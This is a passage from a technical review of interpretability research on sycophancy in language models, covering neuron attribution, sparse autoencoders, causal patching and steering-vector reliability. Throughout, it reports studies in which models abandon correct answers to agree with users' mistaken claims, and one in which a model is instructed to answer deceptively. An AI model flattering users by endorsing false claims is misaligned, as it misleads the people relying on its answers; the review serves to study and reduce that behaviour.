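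The most direct alternative is to patch each neuron separately and measure the effect, but this takes 458,752 forward passes per prompt pair for Llama-3.1-8B and misses effects that appear only when several neurons change together. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the ranking instead. At each training step, they keep a random number of the top-scoring components, replace the others with their values from a contrasting prompt, and adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. The method ranked first on a public benchmark for finding circuits, scoring 5.6 to the runner-up's 1.95. However, it needs thousands of training steps per task, and the benchmark did not include sycophancy.

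### Sparse autoencoder scores and scores for attention heads

In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues used another method to choose the 3% of neurons that they retrained. They passed activations through a sparse autoencoder, then trained a linear probe to predict sycophancy from the resulting features. The probe gives each feature a weight, and the autoencoder's decoder maps these weights back into the space that the MLP reads from. The researchers used the result to score each neuron.

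A probe can combine many weak signals that a neuron-by-neuron difference would miss. But it needs labelled examples and a trained autoencoder for each layer studied, and it loses anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. It also selects whatever predicts sycophancy, which could include a neuron that only detects an apologetic tone. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, selecting 3% of the neurons would give a list of nearly 14,000, about 30 times as many as contrastive neuron attribution keeps.

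*No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of how models respond to being addressed directly, uses the difference in mean activation to choose one sycophancy feature in each layer. It then ablates each feature on separate validation data and picks the layer where ablation reduces sycophancy most, so a layer is not favored just because its activations are large.

Attention heads need a different score because a head writes a whole vector to the residual stream. A write-norm score takes the head's average output on each side of the contrast, subtracts one from the other and measures the length of the result:

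write norm = ‖mean output on the positive side − mean output on the negative side‖

This method needs only forward passes. Its main weakness is that it ignores direction, so a head can score highly even if later layers never use what it writes or another head cancels it.

A neuron's write norm is |δ| times the length of its down-projection column, but contrastive neuron attribution leaves out the column length. It therefore ranks a neuron with a difference of 2 and a column of length 0.1 above one with a difference of 0.5 and a column of length 1, even though the first neuron changes the residual stream less.

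Probe accuracy can also be misleading for attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that probes could separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic cases in the residual stream, the MLPs and the attention heads, but steering worked best in a small set of middle-layer heads.

### Which token to read

Contrastive neuron attribution records activations only at the last token of each prompt, so it misses neurons that matter only at earlier tokens. Arora and colleagues scored neurons at every position in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model has to continue with "have" rather than "has". At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and encoded whether the noun was plural. At "cars", the last token, they were mostly in very late layers and encoded the form of the coming verb. Recording only the last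 token would have found the neurons for the verb form but missed most of those that encoded the plural. In the Sydney prompt, it could likewise miss a neuron that fires on "I think" and whose output attention heads carry to later tokens.

Sycophancy may also develop after the prompt ends. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, studied four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. In each conversation, the user shared personal context and then suggested a wrong answer to a school science question. To measure each sentence's effect on the final answer, Duszenko cut the reasoning off before and after the sentence and had the model complete it 20 times from each point. A sentence counted as a sycophantic anchor if including it lowered the share of correct final answers by at least 50 percentage points.

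In one case, the user said a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that tidal waves were among the events typical of plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, it cited the tsunami as a reason to agree with the user, and the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's fell from 5.4 to −2.4. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the reasoning.

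Probes trained to detect sycophancy reached 55% to 68% accuracy at the last prompt token and 73% to 78% at the anchor, compared with 50% for chance. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during generation and is not already determined by the prompt. The buildup is well supported for the Llama model, where accuracy rose from 55% to 73%. But for the smallest Qwen model, accuracy was already 68% before generation and rose only to 77% at the anchor, so much of the signal was present from the start.

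Some of the increase may also come from the text itself, since by the anchor the model has written sentences that a probe can detect. In a related test, a classifier given only the words did 15 points worse than the activation probe for the Llama model but 9 points better for Falcon-H1R.

For a model that immediately answers with a single letter, the last prompt token is a sensible place to record activations, because the model computes its answer there. For a model that reasons first, researchers should also record activations during the reasoning, although the wording will then also differ between the two sides of the contrast.

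### Why the neurons come from late layers

Herring and colleagues ran their method on three unrelated contrasts: refusal, capital cities and subject-verb agreement. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the last three of 16 layers contain 19% of all neurons, but they contained 87% of the top 200 for refusal, 86.5% for capital cities and 82.5% for agreement. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the last three of 36 layers contained between 57.5% and 68.5% of the top 200 across the three contrasts, and the last quarter of the layers contained at least 95%.

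A safety behaviour, a fact and a grammar rule all gave nearly the same profile, so the profile is little use for understanding any of them. The profile also doesn't come from training the models to be assistants, because the base versions had a similar concentration, averaging 84% in the last three layers for Llama and 66% for Qwen. Most of the neurons on the lists were different, however.

The recording position is one likely cause. At the last prompt token, late layers predict the next word, and all three contrasts change what that word should be. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found at "cars" fit this explanation.

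The score probably contributes too. Contrastive neuron attribution compares raw activations across layers, so if neurons in late layers have larger activations, they will tend to have larger differences, as neuron B did. Arora and colleagues scored neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, at every token position, and found important neurons distributed more evenly through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Their study changed the score, the positions and the model, so we can't tell which change mattered most. Ranking neurons within each layer, or dividing each difference by the spread, while keeping everything else the same, would test the effect of scale.

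Many of the top 200 neurons in Ma and colleagues' gradient ranking were in the middle layers, but in three of the four models the final layer had more than any other. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, had no peak at the end. A last-token search for sycophancy neurons would therefore probably also return a list weighted toward late layers. Running the same search on an unrelated contrast, such as questions about two different capitals, would show how many of those neurons respond to any change in the expected answer.

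## Are single neurons the right thing to look for?

A ranked list of neurons is useful only if a person can work out what each neuron does. For several years most interpretability researchers thought this was usually impossible, so they studied directions and learned features instead. Several studies from 2026 suggest they gave up on neurons too early.

### Why researchers turned away from neurons

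Some neurons, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) shows one neuron that responds to French text and a polysemantic one that activates on six unrelated sequences of tokens. If a sycophancy contrast returned a polysemantic neuron, ablating it could disturb text unrelated to sycophancy.

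The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. Each neuron is then part of many patterns and looks like an arbitrary mixture of concepts when studied alone.

Early attempts to describe neurons in words were consistent with this. Cammarata recounts that Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Shone and Dunlap also cite work from 2021 in which a neuron's explanation changed with the dataset.

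If concepts are patterns across neurons, a direction in activation space is a better target than a single neuron. A contrastive method finds the direction for one concept the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders learn many directions at once, without labels.

### A circuit of about 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether a few neurons could account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentence openings that call for different verb forms, such as "The parents" and "The parent". On 40 new pairs, they let only the top neurons keep their own activations, set all other neurons to their dataset averages, and measured the logit margin between the right and wrong verb forms:

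faithfulness = (margin with the circuit only − margin with no neurons kept) / (margin in the full model − margin with no neurons kept)

If the full model prefers the right verb by 5 logits, by 1 when every neuron is averaged, and by 4.8 when only the circuit is kept, then faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. The reverse test averages only the circuit's neurons, and a score of 0 means that the other neurons recover none of the lost preference. A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests. This count treats one neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

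The result depends on reading activations before the down-projection. A neuron's column has an entry for every coordinate of the residual stream, 4,096 in this model, so a single neuron changes nearly all the output coordinates. A circuit built from output coordinates has to keep a great many of them to preserve its effect. The output coordinates are also arbitrary, because rotating the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights that write to it and read from it would give a model that behaves identically. Hidden units can't be rotated this way, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately.

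Earlier studies had compared SAE features with the output coordinates, which made neurons look much worse than they are. Switching to hidden units closed much of the gap, and scoring them with RelP instead of integrated gradients closed the rest.

The same researchers also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 questions of this type, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

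These results are encouraging for neuron lists, but both tasks have short, definite answers. Sycophancy could involve many more neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that even for these tasks, a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### How many jobs a neuron has

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in each token's chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. To see what a neuron did at those extremes, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases by function.

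AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since a vague description of the topic would often be enough. A harder test is to predict the neuron's activation on each token. Activations simulated from the descriptions reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by ablating the neuron.

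In a preliminary audit of a different model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how weak an activation can be and still be included, and on what counts as one job.

Training history may explain some neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures. In Cammarata's example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which is related to "iy" only through "diy".

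Some theoretical work also supports the idea of specialised neurons. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, show that when data falls into clusters, many MLP neurons each come to activate mainly on one cluster. They also prove that this lets the network learn from less data than methods that rely on a single global representation. They studied regression, so the result makes specialisation in language models more plausible but doesn't establish it.

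### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Much of the older evidence concerned the inputs that activate a neuron. What the neuron adds to the residual stream is a separate matter. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) writes a simple MLP's output as

y = Σ Hⱼvⱼ, with Hⱼ = σ(x · kⱼ)

where x is the input and σ is the nonlinear function. The key vector kⱼ determines when neuron j fires, and the value vector vⱼ, its column of the down-projection, is what it writes. Most current models add a gate, which makes the activation a product of two numbers. It can then be strongly negative.

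The "John" neuron in Llama promotes "John" through negative activations, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John at all.

Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret neurons' outputs. The lens translates a vector inside the model into words, using gradients averaged over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, so the lens's translations need checking. Shone and Dunlap tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

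They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread out, as the older work had said, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A contrast measures only how strongly a neuron fires, not what it writes. If a neuron's activation rises when the user says "I think it's Sydney", the neuron might write "Sydney", but it might also write something about Australia or about the user being unsure. Reading the neuron's column of the output weight matrix, while accounting for the sign of its activation, is a quick check before calling it a sycophancy neuron.

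Averaging can also miss a neuron that writes in both directions. If the user's opinion moves its activation from 0 to +2 on half the questions and from 0 to −2 on the other half, the mean difference is zero and the neuron drops out of the ranking. Treating positive and negative activations as separate features, each with its own average, would keep it in the ranking.

The size of the activation matters too. A neuron that reaches 10 in ordinary text but rises only from 0.1 to 0.4 in the contrast probably stays in its weak range, where descriptions are least reliable.

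Researchers can also choose neurons without a contrast, by looking at the passages that activate them most, their descriptions and their outputs. In Shone and Dunlap's safety tests, neurons chosen this way detected harmful passages better than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. Steering with the neurons was about as effective as steering with trained methods.

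### Taking a direction apart

A direction and a neuron list from the same contrast are closely related. The residual stream is a sum of everything the earlier layers have written, so the difference between two averages is also a sum. If both sides of the contrast end in the same token, the direction measured there in a Llama-type model is

d = Σ Δh + Σ δⱼwⱼ

where Δh is the change in an attention head's mean output, δⱼ is the change in neuron j's mean activation and wⱼ is its column. The sums run over all heads and neurons in the layers up to that point. Neuron j's share of the direction is

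shareⱼ = δⱼ(wⱼ · d) / ‖d‖²

and the shares of all heads and neurons add up to 1. Here is an invented example with a residual stream of only two coordinates, where d = (4, 0):

| Component | Activation difference | Column | Contribution to d | Share of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P | 2 | (0.1, 1) | (0.2, 2) | 5% |
| Neuron Q | 2 | (0.1, −1) | (0.2, −2) | 5% |
| Neuron R | 0.5 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 25% |
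| Attention heads | – | – | (2.6, 0) | 65% |

A two-neuron list ranked by activation difference contains P and Q, which together contribute a tenth of the direction. It omits R and cannot include the attention heads. Omitting the heads could be a serious problem for studying sycophancy, because only attention heads can carry the user's opinion from one token to another, as sycophancy requires. The list also omits the many small changes below the cut-off, which may add up to a large part of d.

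The direction has the opposite problem, because nobody could recover P, Q, R or the heads from the vector (4, 0) alone. It also hides contributions that cancel out. If P is in an earlier layer than Q, the layers between them can read what P wrote before Q removes it, but a direction measured after Q would show almost no sign of this. Steering also loses the gating. A neuron writes only when its input activates it, whereas researchers who steer with d usually add the same vector for every prompt.

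Like a high write norm, a large share of d doesn't make a neuron important for the answer.

Some methods fall between the two. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) finds groups of neurons that activate together and gives each neuron a weight. Multiplying the weights by the down-projection turns a group into a direction in the residual stream, so the researcher knows which neurons make up the direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead splits a steering vector into several directions by training a sparse autoencoder on differences between positive and negative activations. It then steers with each direction to see what it does.

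### Where learned features still do better

The most direct comparison of neurons with learned features uses transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates an MLP layer with a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the features were close copies of single neurons, with similar input and output weights. In the late layers of the Gemma models, these copies made up 5.9% to 37.1% of the features but at least 57.9% of feature activations.

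The copies were also the most reproducible features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and in most configurations, most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Only about 22,000 features recurred in a transcoder with a million. So if a search finds a transcoder feature outside this group, it may find a different one after the transcoder is retrained, whereas the model's own neurons stay fixed.

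Transcoders did clearly better than neurons on specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases, chose the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each, and looked at the text that activated each one most strongly. In that text, the feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988 at separating text with the phrase from text without it. A neuron can therefore separate two sets of prompts almost perfectly even when it activates most strongly on unrelated text. The same could be true of a neuron that separates prompts with "I think" from prompts without it.

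Learned features also kept a clearer meaning over a wider range of activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest these features may have an advantage in early layers. In one case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons when translating the Russian word for "red". Transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons picked out "red" cleanly. A contrast on that word would return three neurons that are each hard to interpret alone.

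Another difficulty is that a small percentage of a large model's neurons can still be a long list. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These neurons have to support everything the model predicts, so a circuit for one behaviour could be far smaller, as it was for verb agreement.

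The same study found that the router may account for some of the apparent selectivity of neurons in mixture-of-experts models. Expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. In two models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. The study did not include this check for the model Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

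testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of prompts matters here too, since one purpose of interpretability is to explain harmful behaviour in situations nobody anticipated. Average loss on ordinary text is a weak test of that. Switching off weak activations could remove most of a rare behaviour and barely change the average, so anyone relying on the 2.9% figure for sycophancy should measure the loss on conversations where the model gives in.

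## Testing whether the selected parts cause the behaviour

A contrast produces a list of parts that respond when the user states an opinion. To find out whether those parts make the model agree, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes. The result depends on how they change the parts and what they use for comparison.

### Information a model carries but doesn't need

Small models trained on bracket sequences give a clear example because the correct procedure is known. In a string such as ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on such strings. They could read from the models' internals how many brackets were open, how far apart two brackets were in the nesting, and which bracket had to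 close next.

Removing the directions that encoded depth and distance had almost no effect on accuracy, although other interventions showed that the attention layer uses both to determine which positions it attends to. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection cut it by about 1 point. A contrast between deeply and shallowly nested strings would have found the depth direction, even though the models were almost as accurate without it.

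Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched a truth probe, and then by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they ablated. Ablating an equal number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

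The direction of the flips also matters. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and the model became no more accurate. A sycophancy test could mislead in the same way if every user in it makes a false claim, because an edit that only makes the model say "no" more often would seem to fix the sycophancy.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A part is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when only that part keeps its original activations. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, measure both by comparing a clean run, which shows the behaviour, with a corrupted run, which doesn't. For sufficiency they use the faithfulness score from the previous section, with the corrupted run in place of the dataset averages. For a circuit C and a measure m of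 the behaviour, the matching score for necessity is

necessity = [m(clean) − m(only C corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

Suppose a model's logit for Sydney minus its logit for Canberra is +1 when the user has named Sydney and −4 when the user has given no opinion, a shift of 5 logits. Copying the activations of a group of neurons from the first run into the second moves this margin from −4 to −2, so the group's faithfulness is 2/5, or 0.4. Copying the same neurons' activations from the second run into the first moves the margin from +1 to −3, so the group's necessity is 4/5, or 0.8. Most of the shift depends on these neurons, but they can't produce that much of it alone, perhaps because they depend on attention heads that deliver the user's opinion. High faithfulness with low necessity would suggest that other parts of the model can also produce the shift.

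Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if it scores at least 85%. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone produces an effect larger than the original one.

A group of neurons can also be sufficient to change an answer without being the only group that is. Cammarata's essay describes an 18-neuron group in Qwen3-32B whose removal changes the answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran a related test on three smaller models, using questions such as who killed the father of the film's main character. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question about the main character's name. This changed the preferred answer to the intermediate one, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

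Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough to change the answer in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened mostly when the model's original margin was below 4 logits, although Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data. If a model only slightly prefers Canberra, many small groups of neurons may be able to change its answer to Sydney, so a changed answer is weak evidence that any one group is special.

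### What to compare the result with

Removing any part of a network can damage it, so researchers need to compare the effect of removing the selected parts with that of removing a random set. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, define necessity using this comparison. They take the model's accuracy after ablating a random set with the same number and types of components as the circuit, subtract its accuracy after ablating the circuit, and divide by the intact model's accuracy. If the model scores 90% intact, 80% after the random ablation and 35% after the circuit ablation, necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

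The random set should also match the selected parts in activation size, because switching off a large activation changes the residual stream more. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares each selected SAE feature with five random features of similar activation at the same token positions. Even among the quarter with the smallest activations, the selected features did more damage than the random ones, so size alone didn't explain their effect.

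Selected neurons can affect the behaviour more than random ones without carrying the information being studied. In a separate experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions also did almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. The model needed them to be active, but they showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital. The equivalent check for sycophancy is to replace a neuron's activation with its value from another conversation in which a user also states an opinion. If the model still gives in to the original user, the neuron probably doesn't carry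 that user's answer, though it could still signal that some opinion is present.

Another control is to ablate a circuit found for an unrelated task, as Li and Subramani did with six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average under one scoring method, and 5.4 points more under another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their task.

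The test questions also have to be different from those used to select the features. Tiwari and colleagues repeated their comparison, ranking features on one half of the statements and ablating them on the other. Ablating features on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The groups ranked in the same order as before, but the gap between the first two was modest.

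### Checking for damage

An intervention can lower a sycophancy score by making the model incoherent. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that steers with SAE features in several layers. It guards against incoherence by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less well. It accepts only results where the steered model's perplexity is between 0.01 and 1.5 times the unsteered model's.

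On Gemma-2-2B, CircuitSteer lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.057, with a perplexity ratio of 1.04. None of eight competing methods produced a valid reduction in sycophancy, and some increased it. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with a random projection, they no longer got a valid result. Under strong steering, accuracy fell from 46% to 43% on a broad knowledge test and from 23.6% to 22.0% on a mathematics test. The lower limit on perplexity is lenient, which matters because repetitive text is easy to predict and scores very low. One of CircuitSteer's toxicity results had a ratio of just 0.12, but the sycophancy result doesn't have this problem.

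Tests for sycophancy also need to check whether the model still agrees with users who are right. Kelkar and colleagues found that contrastive activation addition lowered accuracy when the user was correct, while their vectors for critical roles preserved it. A test with only mistaken users would miss this difference.

Stronger interventions cause more side effects, so comparing two methods only by their effect on behaviour can favour the one that damages the model more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compares steering methods with a simple prompt on two models. No activation method changed behaviour more than the prompt without also causing more side effects.

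### Effects the model would not produce itself

An intervention can also pass these checks by using a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network that has three hidden units. Unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 also holds the input but has no connection to the output, while unit 2 is connected to the output but is always zero.

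Suppose the output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, and a researcher patches from a run with input 3 into a run with input 1. Unit 3 equals the input, unit 2 is 0 in both runs, and unit 1 is 2 higher in the first run than in the second. Patching only along the direction that weights units 1 and 2 equally raises each of them by 1. The output becomes 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the same as if the researcher had patched unit 3. The direction contributes nothing to the output in an ordinary run, but the patch makes it appear to carry the input.

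Researchers can catch this by also patching the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a real case from the same work in which patching one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP changed it by only 8%. The natural change in the MLP includes any natural change along that direction, so the larger effect probably arose because the patch put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter. Some researchers reply that such effects can still be meaningful.

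### Carrying steering and producing sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu asked whether steering acts through the computation that normally makes a model sycophantic. For the contrast, they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct either to be sycophantic or not to be. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the model's answers for sycophancy from 0 to 100.

They took two directions from this contrast, a prompt direction from the last prompt token at layer 15 and a response direction from the average over the response at layer 20. On 300 new questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two instructions. The response direction closed 21.0%, and the two together closed 74.9%. They applied the two directions at different layers and tokens, so these results don't show which direction matters more in general.

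The researchers next looked for the edges that carry the effect of steering with the response direction. An edge is the route by which one component's output reaches another. They used a gradient-based method to rank the edges from layer 20 onwards and kept a connected graph of 2,998 edges, about 4% of the candidates. In separate tests, they let steering act only through this graph or everywhere except through it, then repeated both tests with a random graph.

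| Condition | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 80.2 |
| Full steering | 38.7 |
| Steering through the 2,998-edge graph only | 39.4 |
| Steering through the random graph only | 79.7 |
| Full steering with the 2,998-edge graph removed | 80.0 |
| Full steering with the random graph removed | 37.0 |

The graph accounted for about 98% of the drop in the score on these 64 held-out questions. Its faithfulness was 91.6% and its necessity 99.7%, measured on the model's next-token predictions. The graph is a successful steering circuit by every test described so far.

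The researchers then tested how much of the instruction's effect depends on the same direction. For each question, they measured how strongly the model preferred stored sycophantic answers to stored normal ones under each instruction. In the run with the sycophantic instruction, they replaced part of the layer-20 state with its value from the other run. Replacing only the component along the response direction removed 29.7% of the instruction's effect. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8%. So most of the instruction's effect at that layer lies outside the direction. Replacing the whole state probably didn't remove the entire effect because the researchers replaced it only at response tokens, and later layers can still read the instruction from the prompt.

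It was also harder to trace how the model computes the response direction. The 3,000 highest-ranked edges reproduced its value well, but they didn't form complete paths from the input. The largest connected graph tested, with 14,656 edges, reached only 77.1% faithfulness. For the prompt direction, a connected graph needed 16,451 edges to pass 85% faithfulness.

Finally, the researchers searched for a circuit from the instruction to the answer, without steering. A graph of 9,776 edges was necessary but not sufficient for sycophancy. Removing it lowered the sycophancy score from 82.0 to 20.4, but keeping only this graph gave a score of 27.4. A graph of 99,979 edges preserved the behaviour, with a score of 75.1 against 80.5 in the intact model. However, its faithfulness on the stored answers was 76.8%, below the researchers' threshold, and they didn't test a random graph of the same size.

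The steering graph has 3,000 edges rather than 100,000 partly because it covers only the layers after the intervention, while the larger graph spans the whole model. Steering also leaves the model less to compute. It inserts a change at layer 20, and the later edges only have to pass it on. When an instruction causes the behaviour, the model has to compute that change from the text, along with the instruction's other effects.

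The circuit that carries the effect of steering may therefore differ from the one that produces the behaviour. A neuron might pass on a steering vector efficiently yet contribute little when a real user insists that the answer is Sydney. To show that it contributes, researchers have to patch its activation between ordinary runs with and without the user's opinion, as Hassani and colleagues did. The unsteered runs in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* don't show this, because they covered only cases where the model was asked to be sycophantic.

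The method can find compact circuits where they exist. For refusal in the same model, 699 edges reconstructed the relevant direction, and restoring that direction after ablating a circuit recovered 94% of the lost refusal signal. Sycophancy was more widely spread, but this was found in only one model with one set of instructions.

### Averages that hide reversals

Most of the results above are averages over many questions, and an average can hide prompts on which an intervention backfires. For example, if a vector moves the margin 3 logits in the intended direction on 65 prompts and 2 logits the other way on 35, the mean is still 1.25 logits in the intended direction.

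Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study this at length. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5. Their measure, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to the answer margin against the multiplier. A negative slope means steering has the opposite of its intended effect, which they call anti-steerability. On several datasets, almost half of the prompts were anti-steerable.

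Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some datasets were easier to steer when the target answer was A, and others when it was B, even though the training pairs were balanced between the two letters. Balancing keeps the letter out of the vector, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Steering moved the model's behaviour the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% by dataset. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, because the mean of widely varying differences fits few of them. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations overlapped little along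 the steering direction. Braun (2026) argues in the longer *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a single straight direction is often too simple to capture the behaviour.

This means that researchers can estimate how well a vector will work before they use it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compute

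signal-to-noise ratio = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of the positive side + total variance of the negative side)

where μ is the steering vector. It resembles the difference divided by the spread that can rank single neurons, extended to a whole layer. If μ has length 2 and each side has a total variance of 5, the ratio is 4/10, or 0.4. Across six newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 datasets, the ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. In artificial data with a known correct direction, it also tracked how closely the vector matched that direction. But a high ratio only shows that the two sides are far apart, and a stray difference in wording could separate them as well as sycophancy does.

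Increasing the steering strength doesn't solve the problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts did not respond to steering at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 worked on nearly all of them but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that in 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the task, the prompt's activation already pointed against the steering direction. The paper attributes this to the model not representing the concept for that prompt.

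A study that ablates or steers sycophancy neurons should therefore report the share of prompts where the answer became more sycophantic, as well as the mean change. The scores in the table above don't show whether steering had this effect on any prompts.

### Pilots that collapsed

Small samples can make an intervention look much better than it is. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker tested two models that reason before answering, built on Qwen and Llama. Each model answered yes or no to 52 moral dilemmas, and then the user took the opposite view and asked again. The Qwen model switched to the user's side 31.2% of the time and the Llama model 11.9%.

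haliseker tried several ways to reduce this, including contrastive activation addition with differently built pairs and permanently removing a direction from the weights. Pilots with about 15 to 29 cases showed large effects, which collapsed when haliseker repeated the tests with about 130. The best methods still appeared to cut switching by 5 to 7 percentage points, but that wasn't statistically significant.

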